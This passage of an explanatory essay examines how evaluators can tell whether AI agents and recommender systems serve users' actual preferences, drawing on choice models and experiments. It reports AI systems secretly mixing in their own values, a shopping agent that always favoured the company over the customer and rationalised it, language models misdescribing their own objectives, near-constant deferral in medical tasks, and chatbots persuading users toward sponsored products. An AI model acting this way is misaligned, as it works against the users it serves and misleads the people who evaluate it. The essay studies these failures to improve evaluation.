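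His *Luce Alignment Model* builds on a rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which a person takes each option with a probability proportional to its value to her. Let u be the user's values and v the agent's own. With probability α, the agent chooses as the user would, and otherwise it follows its own values. It therefore takes x from menu A with probability

α · u(x) / Σ u(y) + (1 − α) · v(x) / Σ v(y),

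where the sums run over all options y in A.

Suleymanov's example can be set in the lunch app. An evaluator observes both the user and the agent, and the table shows how often each orders from each restaurant.

| | All open: x | All open: y | All open: z | Only x and y open: x | Only x and y open: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Agent | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

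The user orders from x one and a half times as often as from y, whether or not z is open. Under Luce's rule, the ratio between how often two options are chosen doesn't depend on what else is available. The agent's ratio of x to y changes from 1:1 when all three are open to 7:8 when z is closed. Neither the user's values nor the agent's own would produce this change alone, so the agent must be mixing two different sets of values.

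The size of the change reveals the proportions of the mixture. Write p for the agent's probabilities, q for the user's, S for the full menu and T for the menu of x and y. The evaluator computes

Δ = p(x, S) p(y, T) − p(y, S) p(x, T) = 1/45,

which would be zero if the agent's ratio had stayed the same. He then computes the corresponding quantity with one factor from each of them,

Φ = p(x, S) q(y, T) + q(x, S) p(y, T) − p(y, S) q(x, T) − q(y, S) p(x, T) = 2/45.

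Replacing p with the mixture makes most terms cancel, because the ratios within each set of values are constant. This leaves Δ = α(1 − α)K and Φ = (1 − α)K, where K is the same number in both. Dividing Δ by Φ gives α = 1/2, so the agent follows the user half the time.

The evaluator can now subtract the user's part from the agent's choices. Without that part, the agent would order from x with probability (1/3 − 1/2 · 1/2) / (1/2) = 1/6 when all three are open. The same calculation gives 1/3 for y and 1/2 for z, so the agent's own ranking is z ≻ y ≻ x, the reverse of the user's. Judged only by its evenly divided orders on days with all three open, the agent would have seemed indifferent.

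Suleymanov proves that this works whenever the agent's choices differ from the user's and both fit the model. If their choices are identical, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent shares the user's values or has different values and always defers to her. If the agent later becomes slightly less compliant, for instance after an update, the user loses nothing if it shares her values but may lose a lot if it doesn't.

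Often the evaluator sees only the agent's choices, because the user has stopped making her own. With at least four options, he can almost always still recover the two sets of values that the agent's choices combine, but he can't tell which set is the user's and which is the agent's. An agent that follows the user's values 80% of the time and its own 20% of the time makes the same choices as one with the two sets of values exchanged and the percentages reversed. The evaluator can therefore measure how far apart the two sets are, but he can only assume that the agent mostly obeys its user.

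Even with both sets of choices, u comes from what the user chose. For the user who overlooks x, the model would assign x a lower value than y, and an aligned agent would order from y 70% of the time. The model also treats her randomness as part of her preference. An agent that orders from her true favourite 99% of the time would count as misaligned because it orders from there more often than she does, although most users would be delighted with such an agent.

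Suleymanov points out that in a laboratory the user can be artificial. An evaluator who writes the user's values can test whether the agent follows them without fitting a preference to a real person's choices. This test shows whether the agent follows a preference that someone has specified, but not whether anyone has correctly specified the preference of its real user.

### Agents that misread the menu

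An agent may also choose badly because it has misunderstood what is available. Kops and Tsakas give the example of someone who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from a political science journal, because the agent understands "economics" more broadly than she does. In their model, the agent turns each menu S into its own version I(S) and picks the option it most prefers from that version. The only requirement is that if one menu contains another, the agent's version of the first contains its version of the second.

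This is enough to learn something about the agent's preference. Suppose it picks y from a small menu and x from a larger menu that contains the small one. It must have considered y in the small menu, and therefore in the larger one too, so it ranks x above y. Without such a pattern in the choices, the preference stays unknown, which is why an agent's recommendations can all suit its user even though it ranks the options differently from the user.

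An agent can even share the user's ranking exactly and still serve her badly. In another of Kops and Tsakas's examples, the agent and the user both rank x ≻ y ≻ z, but the agent mixes up the options, taking x for y, y for z and z for x. The results in the lunch app would be these:

- With all three open, it orders from x, as she would.
- With only x and z open, it also orders from x.
- With only x and y open, it thinks y and z are open and orders from y.
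- With only y and z open, it thinks x and z are open and tries to order from x, which is closed.

The agent loses a point for choosing y over x, and the score is undefined if it orders from a closed restaurant. An evaluator who saw only the total might conclude that the agent has the wrong preference and retrain it, even though it needs a correct list of names. The evaluator can check by offering the agent one restaurant at a time. If only x is open and the agent tries to order from y, it is misreading the menu. Kops and Tsakas show that when an agent's errors are consistent in this way, its choices fully reveal both its preference and its misreading.

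A mistaken belief can also hide a bad preference. Suppose an agent would most like to order from z, the user's least favourite restaurant, but wrongly believes that z has closed for good. It ranks x and y as she does, so it orders as she would want as long as one of them is open. Once someone corrects the opening hours, it starts ordering from z every day.

### Consistent agents and whose interests they serve

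When researchers can't easily check an agent against its user's preference, they can check whether it is at least consistent, and they have done so since the first widely used language models. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices, a hundred times in each of four areas: risky assets, payments now or later, payments to oneself or someone else, and food. On Afriat's index, where 1 is perfect consistency, the model averaged between 0.997 and 0.999. People who faced the same version of the task in a parallel experiment averaged between 0.963 and 0.985.

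The model's consistency depended on how the problem was presented. Its average consistency score fell to between 0.70 and 0.90 when Chen and colleagues stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. It also fell when the model had to pick one of eleven listed divisions. People's consistency fell too, but by less. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models may handle such changes better.

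When the model divided money between itself and someone else, it gave the two almost equal weight. On a scale where 1 is completely selfish and 0.5 is even-handed, the model scored 0.51 and the human participants 0.74. Telling it to act as a young child, an elderly person or someone with a college education did not change its estimated preferences. A user who wanted to keep most of the money would have had an agent that chose almost perfectly consistently but gave much of the money away.

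An agent can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything about its user. If it always spends half the budget on each of two goods, whatever their prices, it acts exactly as if it were maximizing the product of the two quantities. Afriat's index is then 1, even if the user is allergic to one of the goods.

An agent's choices can also consistently serve someone other than its user. *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023) reports an experiment with language models as shopping assistants, in which one agent had to recommend one of two films. In all 480 cases, it chose the film that suited the company over the one that suited the customer. When asked to explain one of these choices, it pointed out that the company's film was a romantic comedy, which had been the customer's second choice. The agent's choices had a swaps distance of zero because they perfectly fit a single ranking, the company's.

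Andrews wants to use consistency as a tool for developing models. A developer could ask a model to divide many artificial budgets, compute how far its answers are from satisfying GARP, and penalize that distance in training. The advantage is that no human has to judge which answers are good. Inconsistency can do harm, since someone can take money from an agent whose preferences run in cycles. According to Andrews, several recent studies find that training or longer reasoning reduces inconsistency. He says measuring consistency can't replace other tests, because a consistent model could pursue a terrible objective.

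Knowing an agent's objective would help, and this literature's methods can estimate it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted an objective to the medical decisions of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. For each patient, a model gave the probability of an illness and, separately, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or leave the decision to someone else. Yamin and colleagues then looked for the penalties for a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained the decisions. For example, if a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a model that cannot defer should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 10%.

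The fitted costs accounted for between 61% and 82% of a model's decisions. When the models were asked which costs they used, their answers accounted for only 24% to 60%, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on an agent's own description of its aims. In some tasks, the models almost always left the decision to someone else. This behaviour is highly consistent and fits an objective that assigns almost no cost to deferring, but it would give almost no help to a doctor who wanted it.

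The estimated objective also depended on the prompt. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own probability estimate to its instructions, the model deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. They also told the models which penalties to use and checked whether their decisions changed to match. The fitted penalties usually moved towards the instructed ones, but often stopped short or went too far. Even for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, they moved in the wrong direction in one of eight settings. So a hospital that tells such a model how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm still has to check the model's decisions. It can do this because it knows which penalties it specified.

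## When the system also shapes the choices it is judged by

A hospital can check a model against penalties that the hospital itself specified. The maker of a lunch app has to learn what its users prefer from orders they place on screens the maker designed. Premise (5) is that the system being judged did not shape the choices. If it did, it can score well by influencing those choices instead of serving the user.

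### A default that certifies itself

Suppose all users of a lunch app would be better off with restaurant x than with y. Of these users, 60% accept whichever restaurant the app has preselected, and the other 40% always pick x. If the app preselects y a share d of the time, the share of orders that go to x is

0.4 + 0.6(1 − d).

If each restaurant is the default half the time, x gets 70% of the orders, and the best-fitting preference correctly ranks it first. If y is the default 90% of the time, x gets only 46%, and the best-fitting preference ranks y first. This error occurs whenever y is the default more than five times in six, because the defaults then vary too little for their effects to cancel out.

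An agent that always orders from y now gets a perfect score, although it gives every user the worse lunch. Whoever sets the defaults also decides which agent passes, even though nobody has tampered with the scoring.

This can happen without any bad intentions. Suppose the app's maker preselects whichever restaurant got more orders last month. If y was the default 90% of the time, it got 54% of the orders, so the maker preselects y from then on and its share rises to 60%. If y was the default only 80% of the time, x got 52%, so the maker preselects x from then on and it gets every order. In both cases, the new orders seem to confirm that the maker chose correctly.

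A stronger default can make the record look more reliable. If the default is always y and 95% of users accept it, the swaps distance is only 0.05.

Real defaults can have large effects too. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop internet users and offered one group $10 to change their default search engine for two days, after which they could change it back. Among the Google users who accepted, Bing's share of use was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. Of those who stayed with Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy. Someone who had only the search logs could not tell these two groups apart.

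Allcott and colleagues also used their results to estimate what would happen if Bing became the default on every desktop browser. Its market share would rise by 39 percentage points, but the average user would lose the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would end up using Bing.

### When longer sessions mean lower welfare

A platform that aims only to make its users happy can still fail if it judges their happiness by how much they use it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show this with a model of a person who has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. They assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's true ones.

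Suppose she is watching short videos. After each one, her reflective self wants another with probability q. While she still wants more, a video is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes would otherwise have been worth W. Each video also hooks her impulsive self with probability p, in which case she watches the next one without deciding to.

She wants to watch 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each of these leaves her better off by v − W. After that, her impulsive self keeps her watching for another p/(1 − p) videos on average, which give her nothing and cost her W each. Therefore

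videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

A higher p makes the session longer and her welfare lower. The table shows some examples with W = 1.

| Content | q | p | v | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| More gripping | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3 | 19 | 11 |
| Even more gripping | 0.90 | 0.95 | 3 | 29 | 1 |
| Too gripping | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
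| Interesting for longer | 0.95 | 0 | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Long-winded | 0.95 | 0 | 1.5 | 20 | 10 |

When p reaches 0.96, her reflective self expects to lose more than she gains by opening the app, so she quits. The platform would see sessions grow steadily and then stop. In this example, the value of p that maximizes viewing leaves her with no benefit.

With v fixed, each additional video she wants adds v − W to her welfare, and each additional one she doesn't want subtracts W. More viewing therefore means lower welfare if

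W × extra unwanted videos > (v − W) × extra wanted videos.

With v = 3 and W = 1, this happens when a change adds more than two unwanted videos for every wanted one.

When v can vary too, Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if content maximizes viewing but not welfare, it differs from the content that is best for the user in at least one of two ways. Either it is more gripping, or it keeps her interested for longer while giving her less per video, like a long series of tutorials where a short one would have been enough. This is because if the content isn't more gripping, any extra videos she watches must be ones she wanted. If each video were also worth at least as much to her, her welfare would be higher than with the content that is best for her, which is impossible.

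If gripping videos are also more valuable to the reflective self, making them more gripping can raise both viewing and welfare up to a point. Platforms therefore don't necessarily need to avoid gripping content.

The best-fitting preference can misidentify which choices in such a session were mistakes. Suppose she wanted to watch ten videos but watched 19. After each one, she could watch another or leave. She continued 18 times and left once, so the best-fitting preference ranks watching above leaving, which makes leaving her only apparent mistake. But she was right to leave, and her actual mistakes were the nine times she continued after she had seen enough.

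### What Twitter users said they wanted

In the model, we know what the reflective self wants. To find out what real users want, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users about individual tweets in February 2023 (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

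The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than those in the chronological list, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's selection 0.06 standard deviations higher overall, but its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

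Earlier experiments at Twitter found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological list. So for political tweets, what keeps people on Twitter differs from what they say they want to see. Still, the small positive result for tweets overall is a reason not to dismiss engagement entirely as evidence.

Milli and colleagues also built a third list from the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's list, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

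This comparison can't show that ranking by stated preferences would make people better off. Users may say they don't want a tweet that would have taught them something. The third list was also certain to do well on stated preferences because the researchers built it from the same answers. It drew on only about twenty tweets per user, half of which the algorithm had chosen, so a platform with millions of tweets might get quite different results.

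The algorithm had influenced even the chronological list, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report an experiment from 2023, the year Twitter became X. They randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching it off had no comparable effect. According to Nature Asia, people with the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, while switching it off changed little about whom people followed. An evaluator therefore can't just switch the algorithm off to find out what users would have wanted without it.

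### Which preference should judge the change

If a system changes what people want, an evaluator has to decide whether to judge it by their earlier or later preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, using a model in which an AI system's actions can change how much a person values each outcome.

In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he values this at −100, but seeing them once turns him into a believer who values it at +100. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy theories on three days, and that showing him nothing would be worth zero. The total is −300 by his earlier preference and +300 by his later one. If we judge each day by the preference he has at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Since this is more than zero, a system that maximizes Bob's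 satisfaction by the preference he has at the time will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time effectively use this day-by-day standard. Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably solve the problem, because clickbait increases engagement immediately and does its harm later. Judging by the later preference is even more permissive, since it ignores Bob's original objection.

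The earlier preference isn't a safe standard either. If Bob had already been a believer when he started using a system that follows this standard, the system would keep him one, and if he changed his mind by himself, it would try to change it back. In another example, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. The same system would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it while he was miserable.

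Another option is to use the preferences that the person would have had without the system. But these are hard to know, and they may be worse than the ones a good teacher or therapist could help him develop. Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a more cautious standard. Write EU(π, θ) for the expected value of the system's behaviour π according to preference θ, and π₀ for doing nothing. The behaviour is acceptable only if

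EU(π, θ) ≥ EU(π₀, θ) for every preference θ that the person could come to have.

Like P*, this standard doesn't favor one preference over another when they conflict, and it has a similar weakness. In Bob's case, it allows the system only to do nothing. That seems right for conspiracy theories, but the same numbers could describe a boy who dreads piano lessons and would come to love them, so the numbers alone aren't enough to determine which influence is good.

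A later preference deserves more trust if the person has learned something relevant about the options, and less if the system misled her or hid the alternatives. In the search experiment, only 1.2% of Google users chose Bing when they had to pick a default. Another group got an offer of $10 to use Bing for two weeks, and 58% accepted. Afterwards, 33% of those who accepted chose to keep it, which is about 19% of everyone who got the offer. Many said Bing was better than they had expected, so their later preference was probably better informed. But many also said they had got used to it, so habit may explain part of the change.

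The same distinction applies to a lunch app that lists y first until a user who preferred x comes to prefer y. An agent that always orders from y gets the worst possible score under her earlier preference and a perfect score under her later one. If she tried y because of its position and liked the food, the later preference is the better guide. If the app also stopped showing her x's new menu, its maker shouldn't get credit for her change of mind. An evaluator who doesn't know which of these happened should report both scores.

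### Randomizing what people see

Randomized presentation addresses cases where a default or the order of a list hides what people prefer. It doesn't require using each default equally often. In the example with y as the default 90% of the time, a thousand orders might look like this:

| Default | Orders | From x | Share for x |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| y | 900 | 360 | 40% |

If the app set the defaults at random, the evaluator can give the two rows equal weight. The share for x is then 70%, and the best-fitting preference correctly ranks x first. In this example, the method works even if only 2% of users actively pick x and everyone else accepts the default, because x still gets 51%. But the evaluator would need many orders to be confident with so small a margin.

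Researchers can also randomize someone else's interface. *An engine not a camera* (2024) describes an experiment that rearranged Google's search results to measure how much position alone affects clicks. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that position also has large effects on what AI shopping agents choose, and that these effects differ between models. If a shop records an agent's purchases as the user's own, her best-fitting preference will partly reflect where products appeared on the agent's screen.

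Shuffling a list doesn't help if the system influences people through what it says. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search page or an AI chatbot. The researchers had randomly labelled a fifth of the books as sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time when the search page placed these books near the top, and 26.8% of the time when a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally. That difference was not statistically significant. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, they chose a sponsored book 61.2% of the time.

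The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were no better on average than the rest, and the increase must come from the persuasion. An evaluator who didn't know which books the chatbot was promoting might conclude that people simply liked them more. Telling people about the promotion and labelling the books barely helped, as 55.5% still chose a sponsored one.

Experiments can also change the system they are meant to test. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., showed randomly selected users short clips of celebrities telling them to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and engagement remained higher for weeks afterwards. Luo and colleagues conclude that the algorithm learned from users' reactions that they liked celebrity content and kept recommending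 it.

They interpret this as the algorithm correcting its mistaken estimate of what users wanted. But celebrity videos may just be more gripping, and longer viewing at three in the morning fits both explanations. Either way, an evaluator who randomizes what people see should keep the resulting data out of the recommender's training, or continue measuring long after the experiment ends.

Randomization does little about impulsive viewing. If every video on a platform is gripping, people will watch too many of them in any order.

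### Evidence from outside the system

Because the system's maker controls which options people see and how, an evaluator can address this problem by using choices people made outside the system. For the lunch app, these could be orders that people placed by phone or before they installed the app. Orders from a rival app are less useful if it has a default of its own.

Outside data don't correct for people's ignorance of their options. Google users in the search experiment chose a default search engine with no option preselected, but most had little experience of Bing. Their choices after a trial period with Bing would have been better evidence of their preferences.

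Sometimes the missing information is about people's chances of getting what they want, not their preferences. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) tests recommenders for job seekers in two field experiments. It treats ranking jobs only by how much people like them as misaligned with their welfare, because they also need a realistic chance of being hired. Hiring records can provide information about that chance that clicks on attractive vacancies can't.

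The problem also affects favourable findings about recommenders. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Donnelly and colleagues estimated from a large field experiment that personalized rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a bestseller list did, though some gained much more than others. Personalization may well help people find what they like, but economists usually estimate such benefits from people's choices, which the rankings can influence. Evidence from outside the shop would make the finding more convincing.

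### Asking people afterwards

People's later judgements are most useful for detecting impulsive choices. If users say they wanted to watch ten videos but they watched 19, nine were unwanted in the model, so p/(1 − p) = 9 and p = 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too gripping. However, the platform shouldn't aim only to minimize regret, because people who never open the app don't regret using it.

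People's later judgements of a choice are less useful when they have been persuaded to make it. In the book experiment, people could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between the search page and the various chatbots. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people a chatbot had tried to persuade, and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points among those who had used the search page.

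Most people who had kept a book still wanted it. The chatbot may have directed them to books that suited them just as well, or its sales pitch may still have influenced them when they chose again. Those who gave up their book may have realized it was a poor choice or resented the manipulation. Asking people again after they had read the book would better test whether they liked it.

None of these remedies would detect that a user has come to prefer y because the app listed it first for a year. She would choose y from a shuffled list, order it by phone and say afterwards that she had enjoyed it. To discover the change, the evaluator needs her orders from before she used the app, or a randomly selected group of users for whom the app never listed y first. Either could show that the app had probably changed her preference, but the evaluator would still have to decide whether to judge the agent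 by her old preference or her new one.
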